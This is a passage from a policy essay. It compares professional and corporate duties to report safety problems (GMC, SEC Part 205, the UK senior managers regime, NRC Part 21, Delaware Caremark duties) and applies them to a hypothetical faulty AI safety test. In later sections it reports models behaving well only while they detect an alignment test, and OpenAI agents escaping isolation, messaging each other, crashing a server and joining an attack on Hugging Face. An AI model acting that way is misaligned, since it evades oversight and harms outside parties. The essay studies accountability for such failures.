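The SEC originally wanted lawyers to do more. In November 2002, it proposed what became known as "noisy withdrawal". An outside lawyer would have had to resign if the company failed to deal with a continuing or imminent violation likely to cause substantial financial harm. She would have had to tell the SEC within one business day that she had left for professional reasons, and to disown any filing she had helped prepare that might be materially false. An in-house lawyer could have kept her job but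 would have had to disown the filing. The lawyer wouldn't have explained what was wrong, but the SEC would have known which company to investigate.

Lawyers' groups objected that companies would stop confiding in their lawyers, who would then have fewer chances to talk them out of breaking the law. In January 2003, the SEC adopted the rest of the rules and asked for comments on an alternative that would have made the company, not the lawyer, report the resignation. It never adopted either version. A board can therefore reject a lawyer's warning without anyone outside the company hearing about it, unless the lawyer chooses to disclose it under an exception to confidentiality.

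### Doctors: everyone may have to go outside

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, asks much more of junior people. Under its *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, every doctor has a duty to raise a concern if she believes that colleagues' practice, or the systems and policies where she works, are compromising patients' safety or care. She doesn't need proof or a broken law to report, and can justify an honest and reasonable report even if she turns out to be wrong. Doctors must also follow their workplace's procedure for reporting near misses, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves out.

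The doctor should first tell her manager or another appropriate person, such as the consultant in charge or the medical director. She should do this immediately if patients may be at risk of death or serious harm. The GMC says she must not wait just because she is "not in a position to put the matter right". A doctor in training may instead go to a named person in her training organisation.

Telling her manager doesn't necessarily end the matter. She should contact a regulator, or another body with authority to investigate, if:

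- she can't report locally because she believes the people responsible are part of the problem
- she has reported locally and isn't satisfied that they have taken adequate action
- there is an immediate serious risk to patients and an outside body has responsibility to act.

GMC guidance uses "must" for duties that a doctor has to meet or be able to justify not meeting. It uses "should" for duties that may not apply in her situation, or that she may be unable to meet for reasons outside her control. Going to a regulator is a "should", so she has a duty to do it unless one of those exceptions applies. She has no duty to go public, but she "can consider" it if she has done all she can through the proper channels, has good reason to believe patients are still at risk, and doesn't breach their confidentiality. She should get advice before doing so.

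The GMC gives managers extra duties and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Under part two of the guidance, any doctor who receives a concern must act on it promptly by fixing the problem, investigating it or referring it upward. Doctors with management roles must also make sure that systems exist for reporting and investigating concerns, and that staff who use them are not treated unfairly. Doctors who investigate a concern must tell the person who raised it what action will follow, and how to take the matter further if they aren't satisfied.

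Managers also must not propose or condone contracts that restrict people from disclosing patient safety problems, and no doctor may sign one. If a similar rule had applied to AI executives in 2024, whoever drew up the departure agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign might have committed a professional offence.

The evaluator would be in a very different position under the GMC's model than under the lawyers'. Her manager has said the release date won't change, so she could reasonably think he hasn't taken adequate action. She should then go further up the company if she has time, and to a regulator if that fails.

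Some of this may change, because the GMC (2025) opened a review of the guidance in October 2025 and planned the first significant update since 2012.

### The three systems compared

| | Accountants in companies | Lawyers to US listed companies | UK doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Known or suspected breach of an important law | Credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely | Belief that colleagues or systems are compromising patient safety or care |
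| **First recipient** | Immediate superior | Chief legal officer; for a subordinate, her supervisor | Manager or other appropriate person |
| **Deadline** | "Timely", depending on the harm | At once | Immediately if there is a risk of death or serious harm; otherwise promptly |
| **End of a junior's duty** | Telling a superior | Telling her supervisor | A regulator, if the local response is inadequate |
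| **Extra duties of seniors** | Inform the board, repair the harm, assess the response | Supervisor takes over the report; chief legal officer investigates and replies | Set up reporting systems, protect staff who report |
| **Telling a regulator** | Permitted, unless another law requires it | Permitted in limited cases | Expected in some cases |
| **Heaviest sanction** | Expulsion from the professional body | Ban from practising before the SEC, and civil penalties | Loss of the right to practise |

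An accountant expelled by her professional body can often keep working in a company's finance department, but a doctor who loses her registration cannot practise medicine in Britain. An AI developer that copied any of these professions' rules would have to enforce them through employment contracts.

### How often anyone enforces the rules

There is little evidence that professional bodies often punish people for staying silent. IESBA leaves discipline to national bodies such as ACCA, and its 2026 presentation on how the rules have worked gives no count of accountants disciplined for breaking them.

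The SEC can censure a lawyer who violates Part 205 or bar her from practising before it, temporarily or permanently, according to FindLaw's *Sanctions and discipline*. A lawyer who complies in good faith is safe from discipline under conflicting state rules. Investors can't sue lawyers under Part 205, so enforcement depends on the SEC. In a 2022 speech, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said the agency had done too little to hold lawyers to these standards.

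The SEC has occasionally punished lawyers for staying silent under securities rules other than Part 205. In 2004, John Isselmann, a former general counsel of the manufacturer Electro Scientific Industries, agreed to pay $50,000 to settle a case over his failure to give the board's audit committee important information about the company's accounts. The SEC relied on other rules because Part 205 was not yet in force when the events took place. Isselmann's seniority may have mattered, since a general counsel can't say that he left the matter to his supervisor.

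The GMC's complaint figures don't settle the question. In 2025, it received 10,717 complaints about doctors from members of the public and only 190 from employers, according to Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors*. These cover every kind of complaint, from rudeness to manslaughter, and a patient will rarely know that a doctor kept quiet about a colleague. The 2012 version of the GMC's guidance also said that only "serious or persistent" failures to follow it would put a doctor's registration at risk.

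Rules that nobody enforces can still help, since most professionals presumably want to follow their own code. But a company that copied these rules and expected the threat of punishment to make staff comply would probably be disappointed.

### Does the junior's duty end too soon?

The weakness of reporting upward is that the person above may do nothing. If the evaluator's manager tells nobody about the faulty test, the committee approves the release based on a misleading score. The evaluator could have prevented this with one email to the committee, but under the accountants' and lawyers' rules she may have done everything required of her. The hiker who tells a park ranger about the broken footbridge, then sees him walk away without putting up a sign, should surely warn the next family on the path.

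Supporters of grading can reply that somebody still has the duty. A supervising lawyer who fails to act on a subordinate's report has broken the rules, and the report is evidence against him. The subordinate keeps the right to take her concern further, but she isn't punished for misjudging whether her boss has done enough. She may have no way of finding out, since he could have told the committee without mentioning it to her. And if juniors could lose their careers by trusting their managers, they would have good reason to copy every worry to the board, and the board would soon stop reading them.

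This is a fair reply for the days just after a report, but it gets weaker as the release approaches and the evaluator hears nothing. She needs an answer from her manager. The SEC requires the chief legal officer to tell a lawyer what came of her report, and the GMC requires investigators to do something similar, but Part 205 doesn't require a supervisor to tell his subordinate that he has passed her evidence on. With such a requirement, a junior's duty could end once she had that confirmation. If none arrived by a fixed time, she would have to go up one more level. Either way, she wouldn't need to judge the company's final decision.

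A more demanding written duty may still fail in practice. Doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England suspected that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was harming babies. She was later convicted of murder and attempted murder. Some medical experts dispute the convictions. The public inquiry into the hospital's conduct, led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, did not examine them. It reported in September 2026.

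The Journal's *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* describes a series of missed chances. In August 2015, a clinician dismissed the possibility that someone had deliberately given a baby insulin, and the issue never reached the hospital's managers. In May 2016, senior managers heard concerns about the high death rate and the presence of the same nurse, but she stayed on the ward. The hospital moved her to office work that July, after consultants took their concerns to the executives. It did not call the police until May 2017.

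The GMC's guidance already told doctors to raise concerns outside their organisation if the local response was inadequate. Switalskis' *Thirlwall Inquiry* recounts that Dr Gibbs, one of the consultants, told the inquiry he felt responsible, along with others, for not bypassing hospital management in 2015. Bypassing management was harder than the guidance suggests. *GMC referral 'must never be used as a weapon', says regulator* (Lowden, 2026) reports the inquiry's finding that doctors who raised concerns had faced threats of referral to the GMC itself. The GMC called this "deeply concerning". Junior doctors have less standing than consultants, and more than one in five trainees told the GMC in 2025 that they hesitated to escalate concerns about patients.

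So extending the duties of junior staff would probably not have been enough. Thirlwall put much of the burden on those who receive reports. As quoted in Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, she wrote that once someone reports a suspicion of harm in good faith, "managers and leaders must act". The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for suspicions that a healthcare worker has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately, whether or not they believed the suspicion and however unsure the person reporting it was. They could decide against further action only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record that judgement.

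She also wants every NHS hospital employment contract to require staff to follow the protocol by March 2027. This would cover managers who aren't doctors and so have no duties to the GMC. If an AI developer's contracts included a similar rule for safety tests, the evaluator's manager would have to pass on her report even if he thought the wrong settings made no difference.

Hospitals may never adopt the protocol. Thirlwall reviewed three decades of recommendations from earlier NHS inquiries and found that most had not been implemented.

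## Duties attached to office: finance, nuclear power and company law

The GMC has no power over a hospital manager who isn't a doctor. Lawmakers can cover such managers by attaching a duty to the job itself, so that it binds whoever holds the job. British regulators do this for executives in finance, and American regulators do it for directors of nuclear companies. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, judges have done it for company officers in all industries. AI executives don't need a professional licence, so these systems may suit them better than the rules for doctors or lawyers.

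### Britain's rules for senior managers in finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

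The regulators must approve senior managers before they start work. Each firm must certify every year that staff in other jobs that could do significant harm are fit to hold them. Almost everyone at the firm, apart from people such as cleaners and receptionists, must follow these conduct rules:

1. Act with integrity.
2. Act with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Be open and cooperative with the regulators.
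4. Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly.
5. Observe proper standards of market conduct.
6. Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

Senior managers have four more duties. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to make sure it complies with the regulators' requirements. If they delegate, they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and oversee the work. They must also disclose any information the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

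That duty of disclosure requires an external report even if nobody has asked a question. Under FCA guidance, an ordinary employee doesn't have to report directly to the regulator unless reporting is part of her job. A senior manager can usually assume that a colleague is dealing with news from outside the manager's own area, unless he has reason to think nobody is.

The FCA also treats anyone who tries to stop the firm from reporting to the regulator as one of the people responsible for making the report, according to the guidance. Under a similar rule, the manager in the faulty-test case could acquire a duty to report to a regulator if he persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet.

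### Reasonable steps

Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a short document setting out which parts of the business they are in charge of. The firm files it with the regulators, so that if something goes wrong, the regulators can look up who was responsible. This makes it harder for an executive to blame a committee.

When a firm breaks the rules, the regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for that area if he failed to take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in his position. The regulators have to prove that he didn't take those steps. Parliament had planned to put the burden of proof on the manager, but it dropped the idea in 2016.

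The FCA considers what the manager knew and should have known. It also asks whether he tried to inform himself, how he responded to warning signs, and whether he had good grounds for relying on the people who reported to him.

The PRA applied this standard to Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The supplier had given TSB assurances, but the PRA thought he should have checked them more thoroughly.

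The safety committee's members in the faulty-test case are in a similar position. They have a reassuring score from people they trust and no reason to suspect it. Under the reasonable-steps standard, a regulator would ask whether someone in their job should have checked how the team produced it. Asking which version of the model the team tested would take a minute, and the release depends on the answer, so they could plausibly be at fault even though nobody told them about the settings.

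### Jes Staley and the anonymous letter

Since 2016, British banks and large insurers have had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive director. Champions oversee their firm's whistleblowing system, including how well it protects people from retaliation, and report to the board every year. They don't have to handle individual cases.

In June 2016, Barclays received an anonymous letter from someone claiming to be a shareholder. Some of the letter's allegations concerned the chief executive, Jes Staley, who tried to find out who had written it. In 2018, the two regulators fined him a total of £642,430, and the FCA said he was the first person to face a case under the new regime. Each regulator set its fine at 10 per cent of his relevant annual income and then cut it by 30 per cent because he settled early, so the two fines together came to about 14 per cent of that income.

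The regulators found that Staley had broken the rule on skill, care and diligence but not the rule on integrity. Because the letter accused him, he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the investigation. He also should have got express agreement from the staff responsible for whistleblowing before trying to identify the author.

The FCA's enforcement director said the standard of care for a chief executive was "more demanding than for other employees". The rule is worded the same for everyone but requires more of people with more authority. A company could therefore scale its staff's duties by authority without writing a separate rule for each job, though employees would be less certain what they had to do.

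Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to tell the regulators every year about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Its whistleblowers' champions had to attest personally that the whistleblowing system was sound. A champion who signed without checking would have found it hard to blame someone else later.

Staley kept his job in 2018 after pursuing a whistleblower, but he later received a much heavier penalty for misleading the regulator. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) fined him a further £1,107,306.92 and banned him from senior roles in finance. It found that he had recklessly approved a letter from Barclays that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

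### Few penalties, and lighter rules ahead

The regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers under the regime. One was Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, whom the FCA fined £350,000 in 2024 for waiting months to tell it that the tax authority had penalised him. His case is one of the few that directly concerned a senior manager's duty to disclose.

A small number of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find cases hard to prove. Statements of responsibilities may still help in firms that never face a case, because executives who have signed one know which failures they would be responsible for.

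In July 2025, the government and the regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome. The Treasury wanted to reduce the number of senior roles that need advance approval and to take the certification rules out of legislation so that the regulators could replace them with lighter ones. The regulators proposed letting firms update statements of responsibilities less often, with the first changes due in 2026. The proposals kept the reasonable-steps test and senior managers' duty of disclosure. The FCA extended its conduct rules on serious bullying and harassment to firms other than banks from September 2026.

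### Nuclear directors who must call the regulator

In 1974, Congress made the directors of nuclear companies personally responsible for reporting serious defects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carries out that law through Part 21 of its regulations. The current text, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977), covers companies that build, own, run or supply nuclear facilities.

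The duty falls on directors and "responsible officers", meaning presidents, vice-presidents and others with executive authority over the nuclear work. They must notify the NRC when they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of the safety rules relating to such a hazard. They don't have to be sure that a part will fail. They are excused only if they actually know that the NRC has already received written notice. They can have someone else send the report but remain responsible for it.

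The company and its directors have these time limits:

- **60 days** from discovering a possible defect to evaluate it, or to send the NRC an interim report if the evaluation isn't finished
- **5 working days** after the evaluation to tell a director or responsible officer about a defect
- **2 days** after that for the director or officer to notify the NRC, and **30 days** to send a full written report

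A company that used all the time available could take almost ten weeks to make its first full notification. That would be far too slow for a model due out in nine days. Operating plants must report some emergencies within an hour under separate rules.

Part 21 also counts a defect as discovered only when someone completes the document that first identifies it, so a concern that nobody writes down doesn't start the 60-day period.

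Even a written warning can stall among staff before it reaches directors, who can't report a danger they haven't heard about. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water. No one was hurt, but in early 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote to colleagues that the same mistake could damage the core in other conditions. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions. It still hadn't done so in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and about half the reactor's core melted.

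### Penalties and protection in nuclear work

A director who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a personal fine. The maximum, which rises with inflation, now exceeds $350,000 per violation, and each further day can count as another. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for a wilful breach. The NRC can fine a licensed company for failing to report, and it does not need to prove that any director knew.

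Part 21 doesn't oblige junior employees to notify the NRC, but anyone may do so, and the NRC keeps their names confidential as far as the law allows. Companies must post the rules where staff can see them.

Congress later added a section to the 1974 law that forbids employers to punish workers for raising nuclear safety concerns inside or outside the company. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. The NRC can also penalise the company.

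The NRC went further in 1996 with a policy on a "safety-conscious work environment". It expects companies to encourage employees to raise concerns, review those concerns promptly, prioritize them properly and tell the employees what happened. Employees should normally go to the company first, but they can contact the NRC at any time. In a second policy in 2011, the NRC treated this as part of a wider safety culture, in which leaders and staff put safety ahead of competing goals.

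These policies are not binding rules, but the NRC can act when a company's working environment gets bad enough. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained of retaliation, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire independent overseers to monitor how it handled employees' concerns. SB 53 protects covered employees and requires an internal reporting channel, but it gives no California regulator a comparable role in checking whether staff feel able to speak up.

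### Should AI developers run like nuclear plants?

David Robinson called for nuclear-style safeguards when he left OpenAI in October 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". He thought that approach had become too dangerous as models grew more capable.

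Robinson wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning used in nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his argument that a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

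His proposal is more about how companies work than about whom employees must tell. But backup systems depend on people reporting the errors they find and on a schedule that leaves time to fix them. In the faulty-test case, the wrong settings are an ordinary human error. A developer that followed nuclear practice would have had a second person check them before the test, and would not have set a release date until an independent reviewer had accepted the result.

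Nuclear rules also deal well with the evaluator's main difficulty, which is not knowing what a correct test would show. Part 21 treats safety-related testing as part of the component it concerns, so a badly run test can itself be a reportable problem. A parallel rule requires companies licensed to build or manufacture reactors to report a serious breakdown in quality assurance whether or not it produced a defect in the approved design, according to eCFR. Under a similar rule for AI developers, staff could report an unreliable test without first having to argue about whether the model was dangerous.

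The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in other respects. Nuclear engineers judge a part against written technical requirements, many of them decades old, and the NRC can refuse or suspend a plant's licence. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks and revise them often, and no American agency licenses frontier models. A nuclear plant may run the same reactor for forty years, while a developer may have a new model every few months.

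Backups also work best when they fail independently. If one cooling pump breaks, a separate pump with its own power supply will probably still run. But Robinson himself warned that models may detect an alignment test, which checks whether they behave as intended, and behave well only while it lasts. Nuclear engineers have little experience with equipment that behaves differently during an inspection. If a model does this, a second test might miss a problem for the same reason the first did.

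Duties on directors don't ensure that directors will answer for a failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the plant delay shutting down for an inspection. Juries later convicted an engineer and an engineering manager of misleading the NRC, but prosecutors charged no top executives.

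None of this defeats Robinson's main point, since developers could adopt independent checks and slower releases without nuclear-style technical standards. But it does mean they couldn't simply copy the nuclear industry's rules. C5N reports that Robinson was still deciding how his proposal would work in practice.

### What Delaware officers owe the board

Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors have had a duty under Delaware law to oversee their companies. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and they must respond to warning signs, or "red flags". The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended this oversight duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day.

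Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's. They alleged that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that employees feared retaliation, and that he failed to report the problem to the directors. They also accused him of harassing employees himself. By then, workers had filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and gone on strike in several cities.

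The judge, J. Travis Laster, reasoned that directors can't oversee a company unless its officers tell them what is happening. He imagined an officer telling the board that officers had no obligation to gather information or report warning signs, and the directors quickly correcting or replacing that officer. Officers must therefore make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, look for red flags, and either deal with them or report them upward.

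An officer's duty normally covers only the officer's own area. The chief financial officer has to oversee finance, but the head of sales doesn't. The chief executive and the chief compliance officer will probably have to oversee the whole company. Laster allowed for exceptions when a red flag is especially prominent. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as "not in my area".

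At an AI developer, this would place the main duty on the chief executive and whoever runs safety testing. A vice-president of sales who heard about the faulty test might have to report it only if he had credible information that the company was breaking the law, for example by violating SB 53. The decision doesn't cover the evaluator, because she isn't an officer. But employees are also agents of their employer, and generally have some duty to pass on information the employer needs.

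Laster relied on an earlier case about airline safety. Officers of Tower Air, an American airline, allegedly did nothing after its safety director told them about poor aircraft maintenance. In 2005, a federal appeals court let a claim against them go ahead because such inaction was hard to explain except as bad faith. The court was less sure that failing to tell the board was also a breach, but the McDonald's decision largely removed that doubt.

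### Why officers rarely have to pay

An officer breaches the duty of oversight only if he acts in bad faith, either by consciously failing to try to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring red flags. An officer who carelessly misreads a test report isn't liable, and even gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness, isn't enough. This standard is much harder for a claimant to meet than Britain's reasonable-steps test.

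The claim also belongs to the company. Shareholders who want to sue on its behalf must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the request fairly. In March 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) ended the claim against Fairhurst under this requirement, so the case that established the officers' duty never went to trial. Laster had already dismissed the claims against nine directors, so the shareholders could no longer argue that fear of liability stopped those directors from judging the claim against Fairhurst.

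A good reporting system is a strong defence for directors and officers sued over a safety failure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft above Portland, Oregon. Workers had failed to put back the bolts that held the panel in place and had kept no record of removing them. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and officers, but the court dismissed the case in August 2026, as Larkin, Bookout and Bannon explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The board had received regular safety reports for years and had agreed to slow production to improve quality. The judge worried that, under the shareholders' theory, good reporting would become evidence of disloyalty.

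That worry is reasonable, because directors might ask for fewer reports if every report could later be used against them. But a board can receive hundreds of pages and miss the error that matters. In the faulty-test case, even an excellent reporting system could consistently give the committee and the board the wrong score.

Claimants do better when a company goes bankrupt, because its old board no longer controls the claim. Teligent, a drug manufacturer, collapsed after repeated warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration. The official handling its affairs had access to internal emails and didn't need the former directors' permission to sue. In September 2025, a judge let him pursue claims that the chief executive and chief scientific officer had not told the board about known problems, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. The judge dismissed the claim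 against the finance chief, partly because drug regulation was outside his main responsibilities.

She also said that a board falls short if it lets managers choose whether to report on the company's central compliance risks. OpenAI lets its Compliance team decide when a safety concern should go to the board's safety committee. A court probably wouldn't condemn that arrangement on its own, since the committee can demand information, but a rule requiring certain reports would protect the directors better.

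Laws such as SB 53 could also make the Delaware duty more demanding. The judge in the Boeing case distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh for themselves, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey. An executive who ignored a voluntary safety framework might once have defended this as a business decision. That defense would be weaker now that SB 53 requires large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish.

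### People who would rather not know

A duty that applies only once someone knows about a problem can encourage people to avoid finding out. An executive can tell her staff to bring her only problems they have already solved, or wait until after the release to ask how a test went. The three systems deal with this differently.

| | British senior managers | US nuclear directors | Delaware officers |
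|---|---|---|---|
| **What sets off the duty** | Holding the role; what the manager knew or ought to have known | Obtaining information that reasonably indicates a serious defect | Holding the role; what the officer knows or should know within his area |
| **What they must do** | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches; disclose important information to regulators | Notify the NRC | Set up reporting systems; deal with red flags or report them upward |
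| **What makes them personally liable** | Falling short of what regulators could reasonably expect | Knowingly and consciously failing to notify | Bad faith |
| **Does avoiding knowledge help them?** | Usually not | Possibly, though the company can still pay | Only if nobody can prove it was deliberate |

British regulators can penalise a manager for failing to ask questions that a competent person in his job would have asked, without having to prove that he meant to stay ignorant. This is the strongest answer to wilful blindness, but it can also lead to penalties for a manager who was merely disorganised or overworked.

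The NRC requires companies to have procedures that get information to a director quickly, and can fine a licensed company that doesn't. The director is harder to fine, because personal fines require a conscious failure. If staff never complete the document that starts the 60 days, it would be hard to show that the director knew of a problem.

In Delaware, an officer who deliberately keeps himself ignorant can be acting in bad faith. Laster called it "unfathomable" that a board would approve an officer's plan to do this. But a claimant has to prove what the officer was thinking, and the officer is unlikely to have left a written record of it.

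A trial over Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, illustrates the problem. Listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. In February 2026, a Blue Bell vice-president testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the then chief executive stopped further testing and distributed the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). If that is true, the chief executive had seen a warning and chose not to investigate further.

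It was the first Caremark case to reach trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published soon after the trial ended in March, the directors were still very likely to win because bad faith is so hard to prove.

An executive in the faulty-test case could therefore be at fault for a problem nobody told her about, but how easily depends on the legal regime. Under the British standard, regulators would have to prove that she had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the tests were sound. Under Part 21, the company might have to pay a penalty even if she did not. Under Delaware law, she would be liable only if she had consciously neglected to set up a way for such problems to be reported to her, or had seen the warning signs and ignored them. If she had told the team that she didn't want to hear about any more problems before the launch,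 their emails might be enough to meet the Delaware standard.

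## How graded duties would work inside an AI developer

When a British bank breaks the rules, its regulators can look up which executive was in charge. No regulator can reliably do the same for an AI developer. At most, the laws passed so far encourage the company to put a senior person in charge of safety, and they penalise only the company if that person does the job badly.

### Proposals for personal accountability

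Illinois has gone furthest among the three states with frontier AI laws. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" to carry out the safety framework. An auditor could therefore criticise a company whose head of safety can't delay a release. But the Act doesn't define internal controls, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so auditors will have to decide how much power is enough. The developer is liable for any fine under the Act.

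An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Wiley's summary of the final version, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists only "internal governance practices". The state could still add a similar requirement, because the Act's new oversight office can write regulations. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the heads of the banks it regulates to sign an annual cybersecurity statement.

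California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to personal accountability. It would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. Under an earlier draft, signing a false statement would have been perjury.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, repeats the Illinois wording about senior personnel. It also requires the lead assessor at an outside verification organisation to personally sign a certification that the organisation's report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. That provision doesn't require the executive who gave the assessor the test scores to sign. Executives might face more risk under the bill's emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend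 a dangerous model, and wilfully breaking such an order would be a crime.

Other proposals deliberately leave individuals out. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophic harm their models cause, without victims having to prove a defect. This makes sense for compensating victims, since no evaluator could pay for a billion dollars of damage, but it doesn't establish what employees should do about a bad test result.

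Britain's regulators have considered whether banks should name a senior manager responsible for AI. Most responses opposed this, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*. A bank can plausibly leave AI to the executives who already run lending or technology. But an AI developer's whole business is AI, so naming one person responsible for "AI" would be little use. Regulators would need to know who was responsible for testing, security and the decision to release.

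Under a proposal by Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, engineers would need a federal licence to build commercial AI products. A board of practitioners and members of the public would set technical and ethical standards. Engineers could report colleagues who broke them, and offenders could lose their licences. Sharma hopes engineers would find it easier to refuse to rush if rushing meant risking malpractice. A policy adviser mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* notes that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath", which would be easier to introduce than licensing but, without a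 licensing body, also easier to ignore.

Finally, a company can write personal duties into its own safety framework, though whether anyone can enforce them may depend on which document they are in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law, omits that assignment, according to Not For Private Gain. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second document, so the more specific assignment of responsibility in the first is probably harder to enforce.

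### Access and authority need separate duties

Staff access to information should determine which safety concerns they must report, and their authority to make decisions should determine what they must do about them. If duties depended only on seniority, the evaluator in the faulty-test case would have the weakest duty despite knowing the most. Under the approach proposed here, the evaluator has a strong duty to report the problem and almost no duty to judge it. The chief executive has a strong duty to act and must also make sure that staff can bring concerns to him.

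The escape of OpenAI's models is an example of staff having access without authority, or even understanding. In May 2026, a team noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board, although the agents were working on separate tasks and should have been isolated from one another. Not For Private Gain recounts that the team didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In September, the public still didn't know whether anyone had told the safety committee of OpenAI's board about the earlier escapes.

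A duty to report dangers might not have helped in May, because the team didn't think it had seen one. A duty to report any sign that the agents' isolation had failed would have been more useful, since isolation made the tests safe to run. In June, the responders did make a judgement, and a graded scheme would have required them to send it, with their reasons, to someone with the authority to overrule it.

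### The faulty test, person by person

The illustrative scheme below combines existing rules for AI companies, lawyers, bankers and company officers with some invented parts, including all the deadlines. No company or legislature has adopted it. It covers only internal reports.

The duty begins when someone has reason to think that a release decision depends on an unreliable safety result. They do not have to show that the model is dangerous. Similarly, under American nuclear rules, a badly run safety test can itself be a reportable problem.

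| Person | What they must do | By when | What ends the duty | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Write down what went wrong, save the logs and tell her manager. If he doesn't confirm that the committee has her note, send it there herself | The same day; after 24 hours without confirmation, she goes to the committee | Confirmation that the committee has the note | The SEC's rule for subordinate lawyers; the confirmation and second step are invented |
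| Manager | Forward the note unedited, tell her he has done so, and free up staff for a new test | 24 hours | The committee has the note and people are available to run the test | Anthropic's rule for managers and the Thirlwall protocol; the duty to free up staff is invented |
| Safety committee member | Ask how the team ran each critical test. On receiving the note, withdraw the score and tell the chief executive and board | Before accepting a score; then 48 hours | A valid result, or a written recommendation that treats the result as missing | Britain's reasonable-steps standard; the rest is invented |
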